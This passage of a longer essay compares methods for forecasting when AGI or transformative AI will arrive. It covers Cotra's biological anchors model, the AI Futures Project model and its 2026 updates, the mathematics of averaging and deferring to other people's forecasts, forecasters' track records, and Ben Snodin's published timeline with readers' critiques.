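- how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount
- how quickly computation would get cheaper
- how much companies would be willing to spend on it

The name comes from the first input, the amount of computation needed. Nobody knew this amount, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. One was the computing capacity of a human brain, with different versions for an AI that had to plan over seconds or over years. Another was all the computation done by animal brains in the course of evolution. She gave each comparison a weight and combined them into a mixture within the model.

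Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) came with the model's code, so readers could put in their own numbers, and a link to Elicit, where they could see other people's forecasts for the inputs. An admiring LessWrong reviewer noted that even people who disagreed with the report's emphasis on computation could use the model. Someone who thought a shortage of data would hold AI back could enter a very high computing requirement and have it fall only as fast as data collection improved. The reviewer thought people should adapt the model this way instead of averaging its answer with those from other methods.

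Cotra's own inputs gave a median of about 2050. In August 2022 she moved her personal median to 2040. She had come to think that less capable AI would be enough, because AI that could automate AI research would probably lead to the remaining advances. She had also seen two more years of models improving as they got larger, sometimes surprisingly fast.

By 2026 even 2040 looked late to many forecasters, and Alexander went back to see what had gone wrong. According to his Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra came close on the price of computation and on companies' willingness to spend, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. Her big mistake was to assume that better algorithms would make computation about 30% more effective each year. Data from Epoch AI later put the figure at around 200%.

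Cotra's main evidence had been one study of image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined benchmark. Later research suggested that progress is instead slower on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements, than at the frontier. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other and that many readers would want to change it.

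Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model as about twelve factors of ten. With all its inputs combined, the model has effective computation growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year, which would cover that distance in roughly 22 years. At Epoch's figure of 10.7, it would take under 12 years. The researcher John Crox did the calculation more carefully by putting Epoch's numbers into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, which moved its median for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

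The biological comparisons, which critics found easiest to mock, had much less effect. Removing all of them except the most plausible, a human brain that plans over hours or days, barely changes the answer. A reader in 2020 who had varied the inputs one at a time might have found that the evolutionary history of animals mattered less than a short section based on one paper.

### The AI Futures Project's model

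In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project keeps the idea of effective computation but extends trends in what AI systems can already do instead of taking the requirement from biology. The model first estimates when an AI will be able to replace all of an AI company's programmers (an "Automated Coder"). It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researchers in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. An AI that does so is a "Superhuman AI Researcher", which would make human AI researchers obsolete. Finally, the model estimates how quickly such AI would improve itself.

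This model has a feedback loop that the simpler trend models lack. Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The model also includes factors that slow progress, such as limited computing power for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Anyone can change the inputs to the AI Futures Project's model on its website. The original version relied on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Users could set how quickly that length was doubling, how long a task an Automated Coder would have to manage, and whether each doubling would come faster than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) showed that the third choice could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. The note's own model has 8 inputs, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's.

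By August the project's authors had their own doubts about task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two other trends that users can choose: AI company revenue and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The authors themselves use another mixture, giving some weight to all three trends. They prefer coding uplift because it is easier to say what level of it an Automated Coder would imply.

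They also published a small version that anyone can work out on a calculator. It assumes that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate:

months = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

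We can vary one input at a time here too. Raising the required uplift from 20 to the full model's 32 adds less than four months to the wait. A doubling time of three and a half months shortens it by about six months. Changing the present uplift makes far more difference. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average in an internal survey in April 2026, which would cut the wait to 13 months. An earlier METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04 would make the wait 44 months. So the forecast depends heavily on how much AI is speeding up programmers today, which people could in principle measure but haven't measured well.

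### What changed in November 2026

The forecasts had already changed a lot. The December 2025 model predicted the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, mostly because it represented AI's effect on research differently. Then AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August version hardly changed the dates.

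In early November, after an investigation at Anthropic, METR published estimates that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

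Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model and keep only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

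For the last row, they kept the model's inputs unchanged and discarded every simulation run that didn't match METR's estimate. This is a sensible way to use new evidence, but it works less well when the evidence is surprising, because the remaining runs are the unusual ones. If the model is wrong in a way that none of its inputs can represent, selecting among its runs won't correct the error. The dates moved later again when they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

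All the authors now think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their estimates of the chance that AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Kokotajlo had previously given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The agreement between the methods is weaker support for the forecasts than it appears, because so much of the evidence comes from one company. The authors acknowledged that they wrote the update in a hurry, and they couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong.

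### Arguing about one part at a time

The main argument for decomposition is that other people can criticise a stated model part by part. If Nadia says "40% by 2036" and a friend says "15%", they may have nothing more to discuss. If each has written down a few inputs behind their estimate, they can look for the ones they disagree about.

In the argument over the November figures, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growing computing power also drives AI progress, so to double overall progress, software would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up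 the easy ones, so she guessed that the speed-up now had to be around tenfold. In an informal poll, Anthropic staff had put it at twelvefold.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges individual steps in this argument. Cotra's calculation assumes that computing power for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, but a company whose researchers had become more productive would surely give them more. Doubling that growth rate would by itself speed up progress 1.24 times, according to a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

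Tadepalli also found the speed-up in labour implausible. Under the same kind of model, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the newest AI, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3. The comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI's researchers were weighing the newest AI against an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than no AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is probably higher than 1.3, but not that it is anywhere near 7.

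Another objection concerns the step from AI research to other fields. METR's evidence is about AI that does AI research, so it has no bearing on whether an AI that excels at this will soon excel at everything else, which might need data that is slow to collect. A reader could therefore accept that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027 and still expect a long wait for AI that beats experts in every field.

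None of this settled who was right, but it produced a list of things to find out, starting with how much computing power Anthropic has been using for experiments. Comparing only the forecasts "2027" and "not 2027" could not have produced that list.

### Where do the inputs come from?

Critics object that a forecaster who has no idea when AGI will arrive probably has no idea what the inputs should be either. A model would then replace one guess with ten and make the result look scientific. The AI Futures Project concedes much of this. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that only some of its inputs rest on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

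The blogger Nostalgebraist made a version of this complaint about Cotra's model. It looked complicated, but he thought that it depended on one or two inputs and that many of her values were rough guesses. He focused on Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, and mentioned algorithms only as an afterthought, though they turned out to be the important part. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) adds that estimating how much computation AGI requires is the hard part of any such forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

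A guess can also be unintentionally dishonest. A person who already feels that 2040 is a respectable answer can adjust the inputs until 2040 comes out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* admits that its authors may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen the small model's output before setting his inputs for coding uplift. Kokotajlo was struck that task length, revenue and uplift gave him almost the same date, which made him a little more confident. But he had guessed the inputs for all three himself, and had lengthened one of them partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

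Proponents reply that forecasters rely on intuition either way. Someone who says "2040" without a model has still made assumptions about computing power, algorithms and money, but nobody can check them. Cotra's mistake supports this reply quite well. She flagged her weakest input, other people collected better data on it, and replacing it brought the forecast close to what many forecasters believed six years later. Nobody could have made that correction if she had only written "2050".

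This shows that explicit models are easier to correct, but experiments are needed to test whether they are also more accurate to begin with. Cotra's model was explicit but overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, thought this was partly because it used single values for important inputs, such as algorithmic progress, instead of ranges.

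Yudkowsky objected that the model might be missing a whole scenario. He expected researchers to find a new approach to AI well before the existing one paid off in the 2050s, so AGI could come early through either approach. As of early 2026 no such new approach had appeared, but his reasoning still pointed in the right direction, since existing methods had improved faster than Cotra assumed. Cotra could not have discovered that a scenario was missing by estimating the four inputs more accurately. A forecaster who suspects a gap like this can add a scenario called "something else" and give it some weight.

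Forecasters at the AI Futures Project deal with the problem by adjusting the model's output by hand. In August, Brendan Halstead's result from the model was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and cut it to 60%. In December 2025, Lifland had moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

That December, by contrast, Kokotajlo mostly went with the model over his intuition, which he decided was probably wrong. He had felt that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years off, and the model's dates seemed too late to him. Over the next eleven months, nearly all the news moved his forecast back towards his intuition.

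## The case for starting from other people's forecasts

Nadia spent an evening on her first curve, while some of the people whose forecasts she read afterwards have worked on theirs for years. Supporters of deference think she should have started from those forecasts. A pharmacist may well know things about pharmacies that the forecasters don't, but probably not about chip supply or the cost of training an AI system.

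### Why averages do well

Suppose three forecasters give medians of 2030, 2036 and 2045 for the same milestone, and it arrives in 2037. They miss by seven, one and eight years, or a little over five on average. The average of their dates is exactly 2037, because the two early forecasts are early by a total of eight years and the third is eight years late.

If the milestone instead arrives in 2028, all three forecasts are too late, so their errors don't cancel. The average forecast misses by nine years, which is also the average of the three individual misses. The average forecast's error can never be larger than the average of the individual errors, and it is smaller whenever the true date falls between the earliest and latest forecasts. Someone who has no idea whom to trust should therefore average the forecasts rather than pick one at random.

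One case involves random error and the other involves bias. Averaging reduces random error, as Yaniv (2012) explains, but the average will approach the truth only if the forecasters share little or no bias.

Combining forecasts from three to six people can be enough to cut random error substantially, according to earlier research summarised in Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* (2024). A simple average often does about as well as more complicated ways of weighting them.

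### Average, or follow the best?

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes a chief financial officer who needs an economic forecast. She must decide whether to rely on the member of a forecasting panel who was most accurate over the past six months or to average the whole panel's forecasts.

The psychologists Jack Soll and Richard Larrick built a model, called PAR, of the choice between averaging two people's judgements and following one person. P is the probability of identifying the better judge, A is the difference in their ability, and R is redundancy, or how much of their information they share. Bednarik and Schultze (2015) explain in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* that averaging works better in most situations. Following one person works better when that person is much better and this is easy to see, and its advantage grows when the two share a bias.

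Bednarik and Schultze add the option of an unequal average. They assume that the two estimates are independent and unbiased, and measure accuracy by error variance, the average squared error. If m is the adviser's error variance divided by your own, the best weight to put on the advice is:

weight on advice = 1 ÷ (1 + m)

A plain average leaves (1 + m) ÷ 4 of your original error variance. The average is therefore more accurate than either forecast alone as long as neither has more than three times the other's error variance, or a typical error about 1.7 times as large.

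Nadia is probably outside that range. If her typical error is three times an expert's, her variance is nine times as large and m is 1/9.

| What Nadia does | Error variance left |
|---|---|
| Keeps her own estimate | 100% |
| Averages the two equally | 28% |
| Gives the expert 75% of the weight | 12.5% |
| Copies the expert | 11% |
| Gives the expert 90% of the weight | 10% |

Copying the expert gets her almost the whole benefit. She can also misjudge the weight quite badly without doing much harm. She would choose the weight in the 75% row if she thought her variance was three times the expert's when it was really nine times.

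This is a very good argument for deference if Nadia can recognise an expert, but people don't find it easy to follow. In four of Soll and Larrick's experiments, people picked one of the two estimates nearly half the time and averaged only about a fifth of the time. Soll and Mannes, in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), found that people readily average two strangers' estimates but often ignore advice when one of the estimates is their own.

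### What shared sources do to an average

The argument from averaging needs errors that differ from person to person. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, each with error variance s², and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. To get the variance of their average, add up the n separate variances and the n(n − 1) shared terms of size rs², then divide by n²:

variance of the average = s²(1/n + (n − 1)r/n)

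If ten forecasts are uncorrelated, their average has a tenth of the variance of a single forecast. If each pair has a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the average is s²(0.1 + 0.54), or 0.64s², where s² is the variance of a single forecast. Since 1/0.64 is about 1.6, averaging these ten forecasts reduces the variance as much as averaging about 1.6 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasts are worth | A hundred forecasts are worth |
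|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between forecasters' errors is 0.6, averaging a hundred forecasts is hardly better than averaging ten, and two forecasts with unrelated errors would give a more accurate average than the hundred. Nobody has measured this correlation for AI timelines, so 0.6 is only an illustration. Similar opinions are not a problem when everyone is right, but an outsider can't tell ten people who agree because they are all right from ten who have read the same report.

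Clarke suspected that AI timelines have this problem. In the 2022 post asking people whom they defer to, he worried that everyone was treating everyone else's timeline as an independent impression, when all of them came from the same ten or so people. If so, four people who each tell a newcomer "around 2040" may all be repeating the same forecast.

That October, 91 readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong answered a survey that Clarke had advertised in the post. It asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Clarke and McCaffary, in *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), report that respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order slightly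 but not the overall pattern.

Clarke and McCaffary then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. One group included Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano, along with Cotra's biological anchors model. Someone who carefully consulted all three people would have relied on overlapping reasoning, and might have counted Cotra's low figure for algorithmic progress more than once.

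The survey is weak evidence about how common deference is. Anyone could answer it, so the sample is probably unrepresentative. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a borrowed view their own, and people may like to say that they have their own view. One respondent couldn't remember whether they had answered "inside view" but thought they probably had. Looking back, they decided their view had really been a mix of confusion, some disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. If others answered "inside view" on a similar basis, the survey understates deference.

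People can allow for shared sources if someone points them out. Strueder and Windschitl asked 241 people to forecast imaginary tennis doubles matches with the help of two scouts. In some matches each scout had watched a different player, and in others both scouts had watched both players. When the scouts agreed, people became more confident if the scouts had seen different players, which is the right response. If two scouts start from even odds and both say 70%, the combined chance is about 84% when their evidence is separate and 70% when it is the same.

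In most earlier studies, people largely ignored this sort of difference. Strueder and Windschitl made it obvious, but it is easy to miss in AI forecasts unless the forecasters say where they got them.

### Where forecasters stood at the end of 2026

Four forecasts give an idea of the range Nadia would find if she looked in December 2026. The first is the AI Futures Project's November update. The second is from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, who uses "minimal AGI" to mean AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Digg reported his estimate in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The third is from Sentinel, a forecasting group that had previously expected superhuman AI in 2031. Croxton (2026) covered a change of mind there in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The fourth is from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

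| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 10 November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the author |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | 25 November 2026 | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | November 2026 | About 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |
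| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 20 April to 11 May 2026 | 40% by 2047 |

(The last two rows combine the panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 with the dates it gave if that happens.)

Different milestones explain some of this spread but surely not all of it. The panel's version of AGI has to be on sale at a limited price, and most of the panel has to agree that it has arrived, which could add a few years. But it only has to beat professionals at the 90th percentile, while the AI Futures Project's milestone requires beating the best experts. Yet the AI Futures Project's forecasters put the chance of AI passing the harder test before 2028 at 35% or more, while the median expert on the panel gives a 20% chance of it passing the easier one by 2039.

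The panel also answered half a year earlier, before METR's November estimates of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its forecasts were already becoming outdated while the survey was open. Its three groups gave median forecasts of between three and four hours for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

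The three forecasts from November support one another less than they appear to. Lifland and colleagues called METR's report the biggest single influence on their new dates. Croxton's article is also about AI speeding up research, so Sentinel may have been responding to much of the same evidence.

### Choosing whom to follow

Suppose Nadia decides to be humble and average these forecasts. She wants the chance of something like AGI before 2028, and she ignores the differences between milestones. She puts the AI Futures Project at 50%, the middle of its range, and Legg at 65%. The panel has to be somewhere between 0% and 20%, because the median expert gives only 20% by 2039. (Sentinel gave no probability, so she leaves it out.)

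Counting each of the three sources once gives between 38% and 45%. Counting each person once gives about 20% at most, because the panel has at least 264 experts and superforecasters and would dominate the result. If she drops the panel because its answers are out of date, she gets nearly 60%. All three rules are reasonable, but choosing among them requires a view about AI, which she was hoping to avoid.

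AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues against simply trusting the experts, because they are nowhere near a consensus and most of them don't seem to have thought much about forecasting AGI. People who build AI tend to expect AGI sooner than academics do. The AI Futures Project has its own forecasts to defend, but the inconsistent answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers support its point.

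Track records seem a better guide. When FutureSearch charted changes in individual forecasters' AGI dates, it preferred people who seemed to have the best records, and noted that most conventionally famous people in AI don't make specific predictions or update them. Choosing forecasters this way probably raises the group's average ability. But it also leaves a small circle of people who read one another's work and sometimes write it together, so their errors are likely to be more correlated.

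Bednarik and Schultze report that a small group of the best judges can usually beat the whole crowd if there is enough data to identify them reliably. No such data exists for AGI dates, because AGI as most of these forecasters define it hasn't arrived, so Nadia has to judge people by their forecasts of other things.

She may also do better not to discount people's forecasts because of their motives, for example by assuming that the heads of AI companies exaggerate to attract investors. A reader of Astral Codex Ten who repeatedly tried this kind of adjustment reported that it was easy to justify but misleading. The reader had more success relying on what people had said and how often they had been right.

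### Who has been right so far

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. It would have been reasonable to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and eighteen.

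| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task done with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
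| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, but his forecasts were still far too low. He hadn't expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath until 2030. His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may have been too high.

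The researchers' forecast for mathematics was 28 years out. Even *AI 2027*, which many people thought wildly aggressive, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would continue, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal progress, even when test scores were low. Steady progress tends to multiply low scores, so going from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as going from 10% to 20%.

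Other records show more accurate forecasts, or errors in the opposite direction. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast in an earlier survey was a FrontierMath score of 40% at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for a cybersecurity test was 20 points too low. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace their scenario had described, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

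AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five famous predictions by September. Four had failed because their dates were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The sample doesn't represent forecasters in general, because the site picks the loudest predictions, which tend to be extreme. The result does fit Todd's finding that company leaders' forecasts were too early.

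### What this means for deference

Between early 2025 and late 2026, the main problem was that most groups erred in the same direction, as in the example where all three forecasters were too late. Averaging more people's forecasts wouldn't have fixed this, because an average keeps an error that everybody shares. Copying the superforecasters would have been among the worst choices, even though their record on geopolitics would have made it look the most responsible.

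These results are not enough reason for Nadia to copy company leaders, because most of the questions Todd scored depend on whether the fast trend would continue. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will score well on such questions in a period of rapid progress. The correlation formula applies to questions as well as people, so half a dozen correct answers about one trend are much weaker evidence of skill than half a dozen correct answers to unrelated questions.

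She also shouldn't take a few years off every forecast she reads, because she would be counting the same evidence twice when forecasters have already updated on it. The AI Futures Project has already moved its dates a long way, and Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025. The adjustment makes more sense for forecasts that predate the news, such as the panel's.

Underestimating how fast AI test scores would rise doesn't prove that a forecaster's AGI timeline is too long either. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. The panel could have been wrong about AI's progress in mathematics and still be right that the last stage before AGI will take decades.

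Todd's record gives people little reason to trust their own forecasts over other people's. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. This sensible reason led him badly wrong. Nadia had a similar reason for making her curve slow down after 2036. People who work in the field can also misjudge its progress. In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts of AI's software skills for the year, and by the next month they felt much too conservative to her, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026).

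Suppose Nadia wants to combine her own curve with the average of ten experts' forecasts. Her typical error is three times that of any one expert, and her errors are unrelated to theirs. If the experts' errors were also unrelated to one another, the best weight for her own estimate would be about 1%. If their errors are correlated at 0.6, it rises to nearly 7%, because their average is less accurate and an outsider adds information that an eleventh expert wouldn't. Even that small weight is justified only if her estimate really is independent of theirs.

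## What written timelines reveal about unstated assumptions

In 2021 Ben Snodin, who claimed no special insight into AI, spent about 40 hours working out his own timeline and published every step. Readers then critiqued it in detail. He and his readers learned a good deal about his assumptions, but it is much less clear that the exercise improved his forecast.

He gave dates for transformative AI, in the usual sense, and for AGI, which he defined as AI that can do a significant fraction of cognitive tasks as well as any human, at no greater cost. He also assumed that nothing very strange would happen in the meantime unless AI caused it.

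### Snodin's forty hours

Snodin built an inside view first. He started with the chance that AGI would arrive and fail to transform the world, which he calculated by multiplying three probabilities. He gave a 90% chance of no global catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, he gave a 70% chance of no extraordinary economic growth, meaning growth of more than about 20% a year for a couple of decades. If neither happened, he gave a 90% chance that AGI wouldn't change the world's course in some way he hadn't foreseen.

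0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.567, or about 57%

That left 43% for futures in which AGI is transformative, which he split into two scenarios. In the first, weighted at 30%, neural networks basically work, and he used Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, with more cautious inputs than hers, to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. In the second, weighted at 70%, they don't, and he guessed a 1.3% chance of arrival by 2030, 15% by 2050, 30% by 2080 and 80% by 2300.

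His outside view was a weighted average of other people's forecasts:

| Forecast | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cotra's model with her own inputs | 20% |
| A model by Tom Davidson, which starts from the record of comparable efforts, with Davidson's inputs | 20% |
| The same model, adapted by Snodin to transformative AI | 30% |
| A 2016 survey of AI researchers | 10% |
| Two people with early dates, one of them Daniel Kokotajlo | 10% |
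| One person with late dates, Nuño Sempere, with the probabilities halved | 10% |

(He halved Sempere's probabilities because they were for AGI, and he guessed that Sempere gave AGI about an even chance of being transformative.)

Next he listed every bias he could think of that might make a forecast too early, too late, too narrow or too broad. He let some of them cancel out and settled the rest by gut feeling. He shifted the inside view later by three years and multiplied its probabilities by 1.1, and he shifted the outside view later by seven years. These corrections felt to him like more inside view, so he also kept an uncorrected copy of the outside view. The final mixture gave 20% weight to the inside view and 40% each to the corrected and uncorrected outside views.

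| By | AGI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7% | 5% |
| 2040 | 17% | 14% |
| 2050 | 25% | 21% |
| 2080 | 40% | 34% |
| 2100 | 43% | 37% |

The 2030 figures depend less on the method than they appear to in the table. Moving the curves later left a gap at the beginning, which Snodin filled by using his own judgement to extend the final curve backwards.

### The attack on 57%

Snodin knew his 57% was unusual. He thought most people would give AGI about a 90% chance of being transformative. One reader replied that even a 10% chance of AGI *not* being transformative seemed too high.

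The reader argued that AGI would let factories produce intelligent workers, and that nothing physical prevents very fast growth after that. Cyanobacteria can double in 6 to 12 hours, and mice can multiply more than 10,000-fold in a year. In sunny places, a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. Machines that could build and improve other machines might therefore multiply quickly too, and they would be helped by the equivalent of trillions of years of researchers' work.

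Because Snodin wrote down the three factors, it is easy to find where he and the reader disagreed. If the first and last factors stay at 90%, the middle one has to fall from 70% to about 12% for the product to be 10%. The reader would therefore have to believe there was about an 88% chance that AGI would cause explosive growth, compared with Snodin's 30%.

When asked for his reasons, Snodin said he didn't have strong ones. He had learned how hard automation is while working on an automated trading system. He also half remembered the economist Robin Hanson arguing that automation had long advanced at a steady pace. The reader pointed out that Hanson has forecast growth of over 400,000% a year once machines can fully replace human workers, which made him an odd person to cite in support of doubting 20%.

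The reader also made the more useful criticism that the difficulty of automating things is a reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon, but has little bearing on what happens afterwards, since AGI by definition has already overcome it. Snodin had used this difficulty to support a claim about growth. His dates for AGI were also late, so he may well have counted the difficulty twice.

Another reader objected to measuring transformation by growth at all. AI systems might win control of the future in a war that destroyed most of the economy, or they might advise governments but play no part in business. Snodin's other two factors partly allowed for such cases, but he admitted he hadn't thought much about the ways AI could be transformative.

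### Which AGI?

Much of the disagreement was about how to define AGI. The reader who wanted 10% seemed to mean something like a human mind, only better. Snodin's definition required only the ability to do "a significant fraction" of cognitive tasks, so a far weaker system could qualify. Once he saw this, he said he would give the stronger kind of AGI a much higher chance of being transformative, and that he should probably move his AGI dates later.

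These two changes affect the forecast in opposite directions. Suppose weak AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 50% chance of being transformative if it does, which gives a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Strong AGI might have only a 25% chance of arriving by then but an 80% chance of being transformative, which also gives 20%. Either definition works if the person uses it consistently. The error comes from multiplying the chance that one kind of AGI arrives by the chance that the other kind would be transformative.

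Snodin probably made this kind of mistake. Cotra's model estimates when *transformative* AI will arrive, so it already allows for AI that falls short of that standard. Snodin then multiplied its results by 43%, which arguably applies the same discount twice.

Readers spent much of their effort on the 57% figure, though it made little difference to his overall estimate. Replacing it with 10% would have roughly doubled his inside-view estimate, from about 20% by 2100 to about 42%. But the inside view had only a fifth of the weight, so the overall figure of 37% would have risen by less than five points.

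The choice of outside forecasts mattered more, as Snodin said. The two versions of Davidson's model made up half of the outside view and therefore 40% of the whole timeline. Almost all the sources came from one community of people who read each other's work. Snodin said he hadn't consciously chosen them for that reason, and that they were the ones he knew about. A reader suspected that giving 10% to "short timelines people" and 10% to "long timelines people" meant including whatever opinions were around without judging how well anyone reasoned. The reader also noticed that Snodin followed others on dates but ignored them on whether AGI would be transformative. Snodin answered that the 57% was supposed to be his inside view, which he hadn't made clear until then.

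A couple of people who looked at the graph were surprised that the forecaster's AGI curve lay above his curve for transformative AI. He realised he had barely considered AI that transforms the world without being AGI, and said he would now move the two curves a few points closer together.

### A clearer forecast can still be wrong

Before the exercise, Snodin's intuitive median for the arrival of transformative AI was about 2070. Afterwards, he thought transformative AI had less than a 40% chance of arriving this century. He explained that his own view had become more pessimistic, that other people's forecasts were less aggressive than he had thought, and that many of them were about AGI, which he didn't expect to be transformative.

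Most forecasts have since moved the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that over the past five years expert forecasts for AGI have shifted from mid-century towards the near term, and that prediction markets and models based on computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Snodin used a lower standard, yet he gave only a 17% chance of AI meeting it by 2040. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

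Snodin gave AGI, by his weak definition, a 7% chance of arriving by 2030, and it arguably already has. But no economy is growing at 20% a year, so for now the world looks a bit like the one he described, with modest AGI and no transformation. The number his readers criticized has held up better than his dates. That could change quickly, and a few years without explosive growth would prove little.

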